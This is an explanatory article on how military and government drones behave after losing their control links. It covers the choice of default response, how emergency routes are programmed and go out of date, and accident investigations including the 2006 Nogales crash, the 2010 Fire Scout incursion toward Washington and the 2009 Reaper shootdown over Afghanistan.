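Cantwell argues that a drone that has lost its links must behave in a "safe, effective, but most of all, predictable manner". Predictability helps the crew and air traffic controllers, but it can also help an enemy. An enemy who learns that a drone always flies to the same point after losing its link can jam the link and wait there.

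Continuing is harder to justify when satellite navigation is jammed, because the drone then has to follow its route using motion sensors, whose errors build up over time, or by comparing the ground below with stored images. If it continues without a reliable position or a link, it could fly over a city or into another country. The default response to jamming therefore has to depend on whether navigation still works.

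### Four situations

On a training flight near a city, the priority is to protect people on the ground and other aircraft. The drone should keep to its assigned route for a few minutes, so that controllers can find out where it is going, and then circle over sparsely populated land. If the link does not return, it should fly home by a route that avoids towns. Ending the flight immediately would be a mistake, because the drone might be above houses. It should end the flight only at a prepared, empty site, and only if recovery has failed.

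NASA (2009) planned drone flights over the western United States similarly. Its routes ran over or near forests and away from populated areas, and avoided mountains where possible because of the weather. NASA also negotiated landing agreements with emergency sites in advance. It based its planning on a radius of 400 nautical miles, the minimum distance the aircraft could fly on battery power if its only generator failed.

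A drone patrolling near a border may not have time to respond gradually. The RQ-4D flies at about 350 knots, or nearly 11 kilometres a minute, and often needs a turning radius of more than 5 miles. If it is heading straight for the border and takes a minute to react, it will get roughly 19 kilometres closer before it has turned parallel to the border. For such flights, Cantwell describes a default that turns the aircraft away from the border immediately.

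Backup links can delay that turn, because the aircraft continues on the pilot's last instruction while it tries them one by one. Crews can avoid this by switching off the backup links beforehand, so that the aircraft either receives commands on its main link or turns away. This makes the response quicker but increases the chance of losing contact. Designers could instead build a drone that recognises borders by itself, but Cantwell says that each such addition costs millions of dollars to develop and certify.

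On a secret flight over hostile territory, every default has a serious drawback. Circling gives the enemy time to respond, and ending the flight leaves wreckage or, with a parachute, perhaps a complete aircraft. If the crew planned for radio silence, the drone should continue along a route that eventually takes it out of the country. If the link was lost unexpectedly, the drone should leave by the safest exit route stored on board. In both cases it must determine its position accurately, which is why navigation is so important in the dispute over the RQ-170.

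Under constant jamming, the drone should continue a mission that has a fixed time limit and ends with a flight home. Continuing is easier to justify for a drone taking photographs than for one carrying missiles, because an attack may become unlawful or unnecessary after the crew loses contact.

| Situation | Least bad default | Assumption it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Training flight near a city | Stay on the assigned route briefly, circle over sparsely populated land, then return; end the flight only at a prepared site | Navigation works, and the land below is as empty as the planners expected |
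| Patrol near a border | Turn away immediately, then circle on the friendly side | The aircraft has room to turn, and other traffic can keep clear |
| Secret flight over hostile territory | Continue along the planned route out of the country, or take a stored exit route if the loss was unexpected | The drone's estimate of its own position is correct |
| Flight under constant jamming | Continue for a limited time, then return | Navigation survives the jamming, and the mission remains acceptable without a recall |

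## Writing the emergency route and keeping it current

Someone has to translate the choice to circle, fly home, carry on or end the flight into numbers the drone's autopilot can follow. On a Predator or Reaper, those numbers make up the emergency mission. The crew loads it before take-off and should revise it during the flight, because a route home that is safe from one position can take the aircraft into a hillside from another.

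### What the crew enters

Most of the emergency mission is a list of waypoints, each with a position and an altitude. The crew can make the aircraft hold at some of them for a set time, and can choose the entry waypoint, where the aircraft joins the route. A complete plan also includes a place for the aircraft to crash if nobody regains control before the fuel runs out.

The first few minutes after the link fails need their own instructions, because nobody can know in advance where the aircraft will be at that point. The NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007), its final report on the Nogales crash, describes the Predator B's procedure. The crew stored a heading and an altitude before take-off. When the aircraft lost its link, it turned to that heading, went to full power and climbed for 51 seconds at 105 knots. If it was already above the stored altitude, or within 200 feet of it, it skipped the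 climb.

The aircraft then created a waypoint 2.5 nautical miles away along the stored heading, at the stored altitude, and flew towards it. It began flying the fixed waypoints once it had reached both that point and the altitude, or after 30 minutes if it had not.

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which owned the Nogales aircraft, kept three of these routes on the computer in its ground control station. Only one could be active at a time, and the choice depended on the area the aircraft was patrolling. Pilots could change any part of the route in flight, and they often moved the first waypoint to suit the aircraft's position.

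### How the entries go out of date

A stored heading applies wherever the aircraft is. Flying west may be safe just after take-off but lead towards a mountain or a foreign border three hours later. A stored altitude has the same weakness, because the ground may rise and the permitted altitudes may change from one block of airspace to the next.

A planner can check the ground under every leg between the emergency route's fixed waypoints before the flight, but the leg that joins the aircraft to the route starts wherever the link fails. If the aircraft has flown 200 miles past the entry waypoint by then, that leg may cross a town or a border that nobody considered.

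Some entries go out of date even if the aircraft stays in one area. A thunderstorm can move over a holding point, and people can build houses on land that was empty when it was chosen as a crash site. Airspace also opens and closes, so the correct route can depend on the time of day. The FAA-approved route for CBP's border flights ended in restricted airspace near the home airfield, and the aircraft had to hold outside until that airspace became active.

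The holding time goes out of date fastest, because the aircraft burns fuel continuously.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a drone loses its link 300 nautical miles from the crew that will land it, with enough fuel for 6 hours. It cruises at 120 knots, so the flight back takes 2.5 hours, and its planners want it to arrive with an hour's fuel in reserve. It can circle for 6 − 2.5 − 1 = 2.5 hours before it must head back.

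The holding time is F − D/(V − W) − R, where F is the fuel remaining in hours, D the distance home, V the airspeed, W the headwind and R the reserve. With a 30-knot headwind, the drone covers only 90 nautical miles an hour over the ground. The flight home takes 3 hours 20 minutes, which leaves about 1 hour 40 minutes for holding.

Suppose the crew expected calm air and stored a holding time of 2.5 hours. If the drone meets the 30-knot headwind, it arrives with 10 minutes of fuel instead of an hour. With a 40-knot headwind, it runs out of fuel 20 nautical miles short.

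Flying farther from home reduces the available holding time even faster. In calm air, each hour flown directly away uses an hour of fuel and adds an hour to the return, so it cuts the holding time by two hours. The original 2.5 hours would be gone after 75 minutes. If the link failed one hour into that outward flight and the stored holding time was still 2.5 hours, the drone would run out of fuel 120 nautical miles from home.

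These sums assume that the drone burns fuel at the same rate whether it is climbing, circling or cruising, which no real aircraft does. They still show why a fixed holding time is risky on a long flight. A safer instruction would be to leave the holding pattern when the remaining fuel falls to the amount needed for the trip plus the reserve. The aircraft would have to calculate this itself, using its position, its fuel gauge and an estimate of the wind.

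An outdated emergency altitude can make the same drone crash while it still has plenty of fuel. Suppose it takes off from a coastal airfield where the nearest hills reach 5,000 feet, and the crew stores an emergency altitude of 9,000 feet. Hours later it is cruising at 15,000 feet on the far side of a 10,000-foot ridge, and the crew hasn't updated the stored altitude. If the drone follows the Predator B's rules when the link fails, it skips the climb because it is already above 9,000 feet. It then descends to that altitude, turns for home and hits the ridge.

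Without the ridge, the drone would survive but would be harder to contact. Over flat ground, an antenna can reach a drone at 15,000 feet from about 280 kilometres away, but one at 9,000 feet from only about 216 kilometres. Flying home at 120 knots in calm air, the drone would be out of radio range for an extra 17 minutes at the lower altitude. Storing a very high altitude from the start would avoid this but could send the drone into icing conditions or other aircraft's airspace.

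### The crash near Nogales

A CBP crew made the same altitude mistake on the flight that crashed near Nogales on 25 April 2006. Werfelman (2007), in *Reining in the UAs*, describes this as the first unmanned aircraft crash the NTSB had investigated.

The trouble began before take-off, when the pilot's console could not establish an uplink. The aircraft was due to leave Sierra Vista, Arizona, at 17:00 on 24 April. On the manufacturer's advice, a technician swapped the main processor cards of the two consoles. Both consoles then worked, and the aircraft took off at 18:51. CBP had almost no spare parts, and nobody had found out why its consoles had frozen nine times in three months. The NTSB objected that swapping the cards might only have moved the fault to the backup console.

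The pilot who took over at 03:00 had flown the smaller Predator for 519 hours but the Predator B for only 27. The Predator's console did not have the lever that soon stopped the Predator B's engine. CBP had agreed verbally that he could fly only if an instructor was in the ground control station, but the instructor was in a hangar across the ramp.

When the pilot's console froze, he transferred control to the second console at 03:32:57. The checklist required a pilot at each console and matching lever positions on both. He skipped the checklist because he was in a hurry, and the transfer closed the engine's fuel valve.

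An engine warning appeared four seconds later. It was one of several highlighted messages on a lower screen, and its alarm had the same tone as every other fault alarm. The technician heard it but thought it meant the aircraft had lost its backup satellite link.

The pilot did not realise the engine had stopped. According to the technician, the pilot said the second console had frozen too. They cut power to the ground transmitter so that the aircraft would begin its lost-link route. The last data from the aircraft arrived at 03:35:03, about two minutes after the transfer. Because the second console was in fact working, cutting the uplink left the pilot unable to reopen the fuel valve.

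The aircraft had shut down its backup satellite link to save its battery. The link might have helped, because it gave a pilot limited control through the autopilot and the automatic ignition system worked only while the satellite equipment was running. However, the second console could not have used the link, because CBP had not repaired a faulty component.

The instructor arrived shortly after the transmitter shut off and noticed that the levers were in the wrong position. He tried to reconnect from the main ground control station and from a mobile one nearby, but the aircraft was already too low for radio contact. It began its lost-link route without engine power and hit rising desert ground near a house at about 03:50, some 17 minutes after the engine stopped.

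### Faults in the route

The stored route did not cause the crash, because the engine had stopped and the aircraft would have come down on any route. But the NTSB examined how CBP had prepared the route and found faults that could have endangered people whenever an aircraft lost its link.

CBP had no standard, safety-based method for drawing its routes, and had given too little thought to the people and property below them. A contractor chose the waypoints using satellite images on a website. CBP then checked them on the same website, where some images were one to three years old, so the check could miss houses built since then. Neither used another source to confirm that the waypoints were away from populated areas.

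The pilots did not know what path the aircraft would take when it first lost its link. The NTSB called the route "quite complex", and the first leg was especially hard to picture because it depended on the aircraft's position as well as the stored heading and altitude.

The pilot who set up the flight had entered an altitude of 9,000 feet and a heading of 260 degrees, almost due west. CBP's procedure was for the aircraft to climb to 15,000 feet if it lost its link, but nobody raised the stored altitude when the aircraft left the take-off area. The pilot did not realise that the stored altitude could send the aircraft below its protected airspace, a corridor between 14,000 and 16,000 feet along the border.

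The altitude entry made little difference on the night of the crash, because the aircraft could not have held either altitude without engine power. With the engine running, the old entry would have taken the aircraft 5,000 feet below the corridor, into airspace that other pilots could use without contacting controllers. It would also have made the link harder to regain. That same month, the FAA had raised the operating altitude from 13,000 to 15,000 feet so that the ground antenna could keep the aircraft in view.

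The aircraft's stored route also differed from the one the FAA had approved. Under the approved procedure, it would turn north and move through the corridor towards Sierra Vista, holding for 30 minutes at each set location, until it reached the restricted airspace near the airfield. The stored route did not lead back to the airfield. In a separate letter to the FAA, the NTSB said that CBP routinely changed its routes without updating the authorisation or telling controllers.

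The controllers did not know the approved route either. They expected the aircraft to return to Sierra Vista because it had done so after losing its link on earlier flights. Their supervisor waited about 45 minutes for the pilot to report that the aircraft had landed, and then did not know what to do.

Nobody declared an emergency or issued the usual alert for a missing aircraft, and the controllers responsible for the airspace did not know where it was for nearly three hours. The control centre's manager later said he had not considered the crash an aircraft accident because nobody had been on board. With an accurate route, the controllers would at least have known where to start looking, though knowing the planned route did not help searchers find the Predator the U.S. Air Force lost in September 2017.

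The NTSB also found that the route had no safe place to crash, so an aircraft that never regained its link could come down anywhere along the loop. Warwick's early report in Flight International had described a safer plan, in which the aircraft was supposed to fly to a safe area near its base, wait 30 minutes for the link, and then come down at a chosen site. The 30-minute wait matches the FAA's procedure, but the NTSB's later and more detailed investigation found no provision for a crash site.

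### The recommendations and what followed

The NTSB's *Brief of Aviation Accident* (2007) lists 22 recommendations, 17 for CBP and 5 for the FAA. Those most relevant to the route asked CBP to:

- draw routes that reduced the danger to people below, gave the best chance of regaining the link and, if that failed, led to a safe crash zone
- train pilots in how the aircraft would behave on those routes
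- keep the transponder working after an engine failure, and provide enough electricity for other essential systems
- find a way to restart the engine without the line-of-sight link
- hold regular face-to-face reviews with local controllers, covering lost-link routes

The FAA's recommendations included applying the emergency procedures for crewed aircraft to drones, and requiring operators to report safety incidents within 30 days.

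The aims in the first recommendation can conflict. Empty land may lie behind hills that block the radio signal, while the best place to regain the link may be above a town. A single crash zone would also help little if the engine failed. At Nogales, the aircraft would have had to reach the zone without power within about 17 minutes. To prepare for engine failures, an operator would need several zones spread along the patrol area.

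By October 2007, CBP had reviewed its drone programme and written new policies and training, which the NTSB said gave it "much stronger operational control and safety oversight". Another proposed change would block the transfer of control if the levers on the two consoles did not match. The NTSB could not judge that change because CBP and General Atomics had not released the design details it requested.

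*Integrating Unmanned Aircraft Systems into the National Airspace System*, by Concannon and Worrells, describes a 2012 survey that asked crews whether their organisations had acted on the recommendations. They analysed 39 responses from CBP employees and contractors who flew or operated sensors on General Atomics drones, a group of fewer than 100 people. Everyone who answered agreed that the lost-link routes reduced the danger to people below and that an unrecovered aircraft would go to a safe zone. All but one agreed that crews were trained in what the aircraft would do.

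Engineering changes also received strong support. Of the 39, 37 agreed that the transponder would keep working if the engine stopped, and 32 agreed that the aircraft could restart its engine without a link. Concannon and Worrells report that General Atomics had changed hardware and software to prevent accidental engine shutdowns.

Crews were much less sure about coordination with air traffic control. Only 22 agreed that their organisation took part in regular reviews, while 7 disagreed and 10 were undecided. This was a serious gap because the reviews were supposed to cover the lost-link routes that CBP had changed without telling controllers before Nogales. Even if crews had much better routes by 2012, controllers may still not have known which one an aircraft was following.

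The survey is weak evidence that the routes were safe. Concannon worked for General Atomics, and respondents were judging their own organisations. Their unanimous answers about the routes show that crews trusted them, but nobody checked the routes against a current map. The FAA's later rule giving controllers access to lost-link routes addresses part of the coordination problem.

### An old route on a Reaper

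Ten years after the NTSB made its recommendations, an outdated emergency mission led to the loss of a military Reaper. The aircraft lost its return link on final approach on 6 May 2017, when another Reaper on the ground interfered with its signal. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation* traces the aircraft's destruction to a failed update at the handover between crews.

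The mission crew's emergency route suited the area where the aircraft had been working. The landing crew had its own route stored in its ground control station and had to send it to the aircraft after taking control. The pilot chose the second waypoint as the entry point, selected the option to send the route and announced that he had done so. His display briefly showed "Emergency Mission Transmitting", but the aircraft never adopted the new route.

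He later lowered the route's altitude to 5,000 feet on his screen. The aircraft would not use the new altitude until he sent the whole emergency mission again, and investigators found no evidence that he did.

About a minute after losing the return link, the crew cut the uplink to start the emergency mission. This was the correct procedure, which the crew of the Predator lost in February 2016 had carried out too late. The Reaper then flew the mission crew's old route, which took it away from the airfield with its return-link transmitters switched off. Neither crew could regain contact.

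The mission crew had not deleted any waypoints before the handover, so the aircraft tried to fly through all of them before returning. It did not have enough fuel, and it crashed two hours and 13 minutes after the return link failed.

Air Force Times' *Air Force investigation finds Reaper crashed after signal lost* (2018) attributes the failed update to the signal problems. That is hard to reconcile with the timing, because the pilot tried to send the route at 20:04 and the crew first noticed interference nearly 14 minutes later. In addition, the interference affected the return link, whereas the new route had to travel over the uplink.

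The pilot's display showed only that the station was transmitting the route, not that the aircraft had received it. A safer design would make the aircraft send back the route it had stored, so the pilot could compare it with the one sent before relying on it. The mission crew could also have prevented the crash by deleting the waypoints the aircraft no longer needed, because the old route would then have been much shorter even if the update had failed.

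A fault on board can also corrupt an emergency mission. On 7 January 2016, a Predator's flight computer developed a memory fault, which U.S. Air Force investigators concluded had probably damaged the stored mission. The computer then reset and lost the uplink, so the crew could not send a correct route. The aircraft headed for the wrong waypoint at the wrong altitude and descended gradually until it hit the ground.

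## Aircraft that did not follow their programmed route

A drone may fail to follow its programmed route even when the route is sound and up to date. Sometimes the aircraft is working but its software sends it somewhere else. In other cases, the fault that cut the link also left the aircraft unable to fly any route. Better lost-link software could prevent the first kind of failure, but it cannot help when the flight computer has no power.

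### The Fire Scout that flew towards Washington

On 2 August 2010, the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter made by Northrop Grumman, at its Patuxent River air station in Maryland. The crew lost the link about 75 minutes after take-off, according to FlightGlobal. A Navy spokesman said a program should then have brought the helicopter straight back to land. AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* reports that it instead flew about 23 miles north-north-west at 2,000 feet and entered the outer ring of the restricted airspace around the capital.

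The published distances mostly agree, although they look inconsistent. The Navy's figure of 20 nautical miles equals 23 ordinary miles, or 37 kilometres. FlightGlobal gives 32 kilometres, which equals 20 ordinary miles. NBC4 Washington's *Rogue Navy Aircraft Entered Restricted Air Space* gives 40 miles, but that is how far the helicopter still was from Washington.

Operators regained control after 20 minutes according to AVweb's *Fallout From The Runaway DC UAV*, but after roughly 30 according to ASIS International's *The Trouble with UAVs* (2011). Over 20 nautical miles, those times imply average speeds of 60 and roughly 40 knots. A helicopter can fly at either speed, so the distance does not show which time is correct.

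The Navy blamed a software anomaly that let the Fire Scout depart from its programmed procedure. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* adds that a crew command apparently arrived just as the aircraft was about to begin its lost-link routine and caused it to abandon the routine. The Navy statements quoted in the press do not mention such a command, so this is plausible but unconfirmed.

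If it is right, the accident resembles the one at Kanoya, where contact briefly returned and cancelled what the autopilot was doing. The software at Kanoya handed back control as designed, but the Fire Scout's programmers may never have decided what should happen if a command arrived during the switch to the lost-link routine. An ordinary test, in which the crew cuts the link and waits, would not reveal this gap. That could explain why the flaw went undetected through more than 1,000 hours of flying by the Fire Scout fleet since December 2006.

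Although its lost-link routine had failed, the helicopter still took commands once the crew restored the link by moving to another ground control station. They landed it at Webster Field, part of the Patuxent River complex. The helicopter's transponder had warned air traffic control that it had lost communications, and AVweb reports no conflicts with other aircraft. The Navy restricted Fire Scout flights, wrote a software fix and expected to resume flying in early September.

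Accounts differ on how close the military came to shooting the helicopter down. Admiral James Winnefeld, who commanded the joint American and Canadian air defence organisation NORAD, was watching from an operations centre. CBS News' *Errant Drone near D.C. almost Shot Down* reports that fighters were about to launch when the Navy regained control. But Malenic's *Northcom Chief Eyes Light-Attack Planes For Homeland Role* reports that Winnefeld told defence reporters the Pentagon was "not close" to shooting it down.

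Both accounts can be true, because commanders have to launch a fighter well before they decide whether to fire. Winnefeld said they were also considering letting the Fire Scout run out of fuel and hoping it came down in a field.

### The Shadow that reached Colorado

On 31 January 2017, soldiers at Fort Huachuca, Arizona, launched an Army Shadow drone from a catapult and lost contact with it almost immediately. They searched the area without success, and the Army concluded that the drone had probably crashed and disintegrated nearby, according to CBS News' *Army drone missing from Arizona found in Colorado*. Nine days after the launch, a hiker found it, missing a wing, in a tree in the mountains west of Denver.

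Stars and Stripes' *Questions hover over Army drone's 630-mile odyssey across western US* reconstructs the flight from radar data analysed by the Civil Air Patrol, a volunteer organisation that helps find missing aircraft. The Shadow flew east into New Mexico, then made a sharp 90-degree turn north over thinly populated country. It disappeared from radar in the mountains near the Colorado border after five hours and ten minutes. It must have been flying at 12,000 feet or more to clear the high ground.

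By then it had covered about 400 miles. The Register's *US military drone goes AWOL, ends up crashing into tree* cites Stars and Stripes but gives the distance as 500 miles. The lower figure fits better, because Stars and Stripes estimates the whole flight at 632 miles and the crash site was another 232 miles away.

The Shadow's 77-mile "range", which some coverage contrasted with this distance, is the reach of the ground station's radio. The aircraft can stay up for eight or nine hours. This one averaged about 77 miles per hour until radar lost it. At that speed, the rest of the journey would have taken three hours, for a total of a little over eight, so it may well have flown until its fuel ran out. Strong south-westerly winds could also have carried it to Colorado sooner, with fuel still on board.

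Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who had worked on unmanned systems policy, suggested to Stars and Stripes that the emergency programming had failed and that the drone kept flying on its last heading. This could explain the long northward leg but not the 90-degree turn before it, since a drone that is only holding its heading does not turn. Either the autopilot was following a stored instruction, or a fault changed the aircraft's course.

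Under the Shadow procedure published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the aircraft would have held at no more than 2,000 feet and opened its parachute after an hour. The Colorado flight was very different, but that does not prove that the equipment failed. A different unit was flying a newer version of the Shadow, and its crew may have stored other instructions.

The Army's investigation should have been able to establish what the crew had entered, but its results were still pending when Stars and Stripes published its account. The Army had declined for weeks to release specifics, and the Shadow's maker, Textron Systems, also refused to discuss the aircraft's capabilities during the investigation. The public evidence therefore does not establish the cause.

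In December 2017, an Indian drone crossed the Line of Actual Control, the de facto border with China, in the Sikkim sector. India's defence ministry said a technical problem had cut the drone's contact with the ground during a training mission, before it crossed. Indian border personnel asked their Chinese counterparts to help locate it. A Chinese military official said the drone had crashed and accused India of violating China's territory.

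The two governments agreed that the drone had crossed the line but disagreed about how serious this was. India briefly explained why the link was lost, but not why the drone failed to turn back. The ministry did not say whether the stored route was wrong, whether the drone departed from it, or whether the technical problem also damaged the autopilot.

### Predators that vanished

On 13 May 2009, a Predator supporting the war in Afghanistan lost its return link and never came back. Nobody found a crash site, so investigators had little to examine except the ground station's records. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009) rules out weather, icing, crew error, lack of fuel and maintenance problems, but gives no cause.

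The disappearance of a Predator on 4 September 2017 is just as poorly documented. A search of its emergency route did not find it. The U.S. Air Force did not appoint an investigator until July 2018, and it reported that he could not establish what happened after the link failed.

According to the report, searchers did not detect the Predator "with certainty" on its emergency route. It might have fallen immediately or flown elsewhere, but it might also have followed the route unnoticed.

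A Predator vanished near Jalalabad, Afghanistan, on 10 July 2011. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation, MQ-1B T/N 06-3174*, the aircraft was in level flight on a clear night, about 20 nautical miles from its launch crew, when its return link failed. Three minutes later, the mission crew asked air traffic controllers to find it on radar, but the controllers could not.

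The launch crew then used a line-of-sight antenna to try to contact the Predator, which was carrying a Hellfire missile. The emergency mission should have taken the aircraft to a set place to wait for this kind of recovery, but the crew never made contact. About three hours after the link failed, commanders reported that the aircraft had crashed, basing the time on their estimate of when it would run out of fuel.

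Because the radar search failed, the investigators thought the Predator might already have crashed. If so, it went from normal flight to a crash in three minutes or less. A fault in the link alone would not bring an aircraft down so suddenly.

### When one fault takes away both

General Atomics, which built the Predator, examined the ground station's records of the July 2011 flight. The only sign of trouble it found before the link failed was the loss of a navigation unit hours earlier. The aircraft had switched to a backup, and the company thought the loss was probably irrelevant. It concluded that a catastrophic failure had most likely cut the link and ended control of the aircraft at the same moment.

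The company listed several single faults that could cut the link. Most were in the primary control module, which contains a power board and the flight computer board. Either board could fail, or several wires could break in the module's power cable.

Any of these faults could also disable the lost-link procedure, because it runs on the same flight computer. The failure would look like an ordinary lost link to the crew, who would expect the aircraft to head home even though nothing on board was flying it.

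Investigators never established that this happened in July 2011. They had no wreckage, and the officer in charge found too little evidence to determine a cause. The same explanation is only a possibility for the Predators that vanished in 2009 and September 2017.

The strongest evidence that such a failure can happen comes from the wreckage of a Predator from the same wing, which crashed on 21 August 2017, two weeks before the September disappearance. It lost its link at 13,000 feet, and the crew was still trying to restore the link when radar controllers reported the crash. General Atomics examined the recovered parts and concluded that the primary control module had most likely failed. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report, MQ-1B, T/N 02-3100* found no evidence that the Predator had attempted its emergency mission.

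Mechanics had replaced the module six days earlier because the previous one malfunctioned during routine checks. The investigators found no problem with the installation or the tests that followed.

This appears to be the crash in south-eastern Turkey that Air Force Times attributed to the loss of a satellite link. Air Combat Command's *MQ-1B PREDATOR ACCIDENT INVESTIGATION RELEASED* could give that impression because it opens by saying that the aircraft lost its connection and then crashed, and names the failed module as the probable cause only later. The lost link was the first symptom the crew could see, but the official report does not treat it as the cause.

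A control module can also fail less abruptly. According to the U.S. Air Force, the Predator whose stored mission was probably corrupted in January 2016 also had a failing module, and its crew received several warnings, including one about an aileron.

Lightning can have the same effect as a failed module. On 5 June 2011, a Predator was supporting troops under fire in the mountains north-east of Jalalabad, among clouds and thunderstorms. The pilot asked to descend into clear air, but controllers refused because other aircraft were flying just below. A relief crew later steered towards the clearest sky. The aircraft reported icing conditions, and 40 seconds later the satellite link failed.

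About 90 seconds after that, the crew saw a brief fragment of data. Such fragments showed that the Predator was out of control and descending rapidly, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Accident Investigation Board Report, MQ-1B, T/N 07-3204*. The investigator concluded that lightning had cut the link and brought the aircraft down before it could complete its return. Searchers never found this Predator either. Without those fragments, its loss might have been as hard to explain as that of the Predator that vanished from the same area five weeks later.

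In another accident that summer, an EQ-4B, a Global Hawk converted to relay communications, was at 51,000 feet over Afghanistan when its pilot in California lost every link. Investigators found that a connector had partly separated, cutting power to the actuators that move the ailerons and spoilers, the wing surfaces that make the aircraft roll. Without roll control, an aircraft cannot turn properly or level its wings after a gust.

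The EQ-4B could not steer after it lost electrical power, so it could not have followed any programmed route home. Radar showed that it kept flying until ordinary turbulence threw it out of control, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Questions Remain over Cause of Global Hawk Crash*. UAS Vision's *Electrical Failure Caused Global Hawk Crash in Afghanistan* puts the loss of control within one minute of the power failure.

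The accident cost about $72.8 million. Both publications date it to 20 August 2011, but *Single Part Breaking Lost a $72 Million Drone* (2012) gives 11 August, which is probably an error.

Only equipment separate from the failed parts could respond to faults like these. A simple backup computer with its own battery might open a parachute even if the main module had failed, but it could not do much more unless the aircraft also had a second way to move its control surfaces. The extra equipment would add weight and might operate by accident.

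### Flying on until the fuel runs out

A Predator with working flight controls can stay in the air for many hours after its crew loses the link. On 14 January 2005, a crew in Southwest Asia had trouble with its computer control system about eight and a half hours into a mission. Both control stations were rebooted, but the link failed and never returned. The Predator ran out of fuel and crashed about 21 hours into the flight.

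The U.S. Air Force's *Loss of control caused Predator crash* (2005) attributes the loss mainly to a hardware failure and to the crew rebooting incorrectly. The aircraft flew for about 12.5 hours without a crew in control. At a Predator's normal cruising speed of 84 miles per hour, it could have covered roughly 1,050 miles in that time.

The Air Force's summary does not give the aircraft's route, so the Predator may not have been a runaway. It might have reached its emergency holding point and circled there for half a day while ground crews tried to contact it. In that case the lost-link procedure worked, and the failure was on the ground. The summary describes the flight as "uncontrolled", which could apply whether the drone was circling as planned or had strayed far from its route.

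### How often the default fails

The best-known public count is *When drones fall from the sky* (Craig Whitlock, Washington Post, 2014), which reported that more than 400 large American military drones had crashed in major accidents since 2001. The link had failed around the time of the crash in more than a quarter of the accidents that the newspaper examined.

The one-quarter figure is the share of crashes that involved a lost link. Judging how well a default lost-link procedure works would require the share of lost links that ended in a crash, which can be very different. For example, most fatal car accidents might happen within a few miles of the driver's home, even though almost all short trips end safely.

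The Post's figure also includes cases in which the accident caused the loss of the link. The Predator with the failed control module would count as a crash with a lost link, although it would have crashed even with a perfect link.

Air Force accounts published since then describe at least nine Predator or Reaper accidents between April 2015 and August 2023 in which some part of the link failed. Six happened during take-off, landing or the approach to an airfield, where interference and crew decisions played a large part. The other three began in cruising flight, the situation for which planners mainly write emergency routes. Investigators traced two of those three to failed control modules but could not explain the third, the disappearance of September 2017.

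None of the nine accidents is a confirmed case of a working aircraft leaving a valid route. The Reaper lost in May 2017 flew its stored mission, but the mission was out of date and the aircraft ran out of fuel on the way. The Fire Scout's kind of failure therefore seems unusual among the Air Force's larger drones, although nine accidents are a small sample and the list is certainly incomplete.

Crash lists also omit failures like the Fire Scout's, in which the lost-link procedure failed outright but the aircraft landed undamaged. Fern and colleagues cite both this incident and the RQ-170 as examples of drones that did not do what their crews expected after losing their links. The Fire Scout incident became public because it happened near Washington. A similar wrong turn over an empty training range might never be reported.

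Other accidents are hard to classify. The Register mentions a Shadow that went out of control in 2009 and crashed into a political party's offices in Mosul, Iraq, and another that crashed near a school in Pennsylvania in 2014, but does not say whether either had lost its link. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *RQ-4 Pilot and Instructor Faulted in Crash that Destroyed $64 Million Drone* reports that the Global Hawk that crashed in North Dakota in 2021 flew home on a preprogrammed route, but began its final approach 4,000 feet too high and came down nearly seven miles from the base. That crash counts as a failure of the default procedure only if the procedure includes the landing.

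The larger gap in the record is how often lost-link procedures worked. An air force investigates a destroyed Reaper and publishes a report, but it has little reason to announce that a Reaper lost its link for ten minutes, flew to its holding point and resumed its mission. The Register describes lost links as routine and says they seldom have serious consequences. At Nogales, controllers expected the aircraft to return partly because it had done so before.

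The Predator that vanished in September 2017 had flown 25,002 hours, and the one that crashed two weeks earlier had flown 19,547. Both had presumably lost and regained their links many times, but the investigation reports give no totals.

Without the total number of lost links, the nine accidents are compatible with almost any failure rate. The rate would be one in 100 if there were 900 lost links, but one in 10,000 if there were 90,000. Ground stations keep data logs, so an air force could count how many links stayed down long enough to trigger the procedure and how many aircraft then completed their routes.

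## Stopping a runaway, and the Reaper shot down in 2009

An air force needs a way to stop a runaway drone that is heading for a city or a border. It can shoot the drone down or equip it with an onboard termination system that ends the flight. The US Air Force shot down one of its own Reapers over Afghanistan in 2009. In 1999, a termination system destroyed a Global Hawk that was working properly.

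### The Reaper over northern Afghanistan

At about 5:30 a.m. Kabul time on 13 September 2009, a Reaper on a combat mission crashed into a mountainside in northern Afghanistan. According to United States Air Forces Central's *Reaper Crashes in Afghanistan* (2009), issued the same day, the crew had lost "positive control" and the aircraft stayed on a course that would take it out of Afghan airspace. A crewed Air Force aircraft then "took proactive measures" to bring the Reaper down in a remote area. The command had no reports of civilian injuries or damage to civilian property.

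The statement did not name the type of aircraft, the weapon or the country across the border. A spokesman, Captain Frank Hartnett, soon supplied some of these details. Harwood, in *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan*, reports that an F-15E fighter fired one Sidewinder, a heat-seeking missile, after every effort to restore contact had failed. Hartnett told him that no Reaper had previously crashed because of a loss of control. Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down* describes the incident as the first time a pilot had to shoot down an errant drone, and quotes Hartnett as saying that the order came only "after exhausting all options".

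More details emerged in July 2010, when WikiLeaks released nearly 92,000 documents about the war (ProPublica, *A Reading List to Put the WikiLeaks ‘War Logs’ in Context*, 2010). The New York Times used some of them to describe the shootdown, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* summarises the Times report. In this version, the Reaper was heading for Tajikistan and the fighter came from Bagram, a large American base near Kabul. The missile knocked out the Reaper's engine. The crew then regained control at the last minute and deliberately steered the aircraft into a remote mountainside.

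This is compatible with the official statement, which mentions the mountain but not how the Reaper came to hit it. Harwood's article attributes the crash to the missile alone. The later version is more specific, but the magazine reports it third-hand, and the Air Force's public statements from 2009 do not mention the crew regaining control.

StrategyPage's *Attrition* (2009) is a less reliable contemporary account. It places the loss in western Afghanistan, contradicting the Air Force, and suggests that the aircraft might have reached Tajikistan or China.

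### Why the Reaper did not turn back

United States Air Forces Central said it would convene a board to investigate, but no report from that board appears to be public. The available accounts do not explain why the link failed, what emergency mission the crew had loaded, or whether the aircraft started it.

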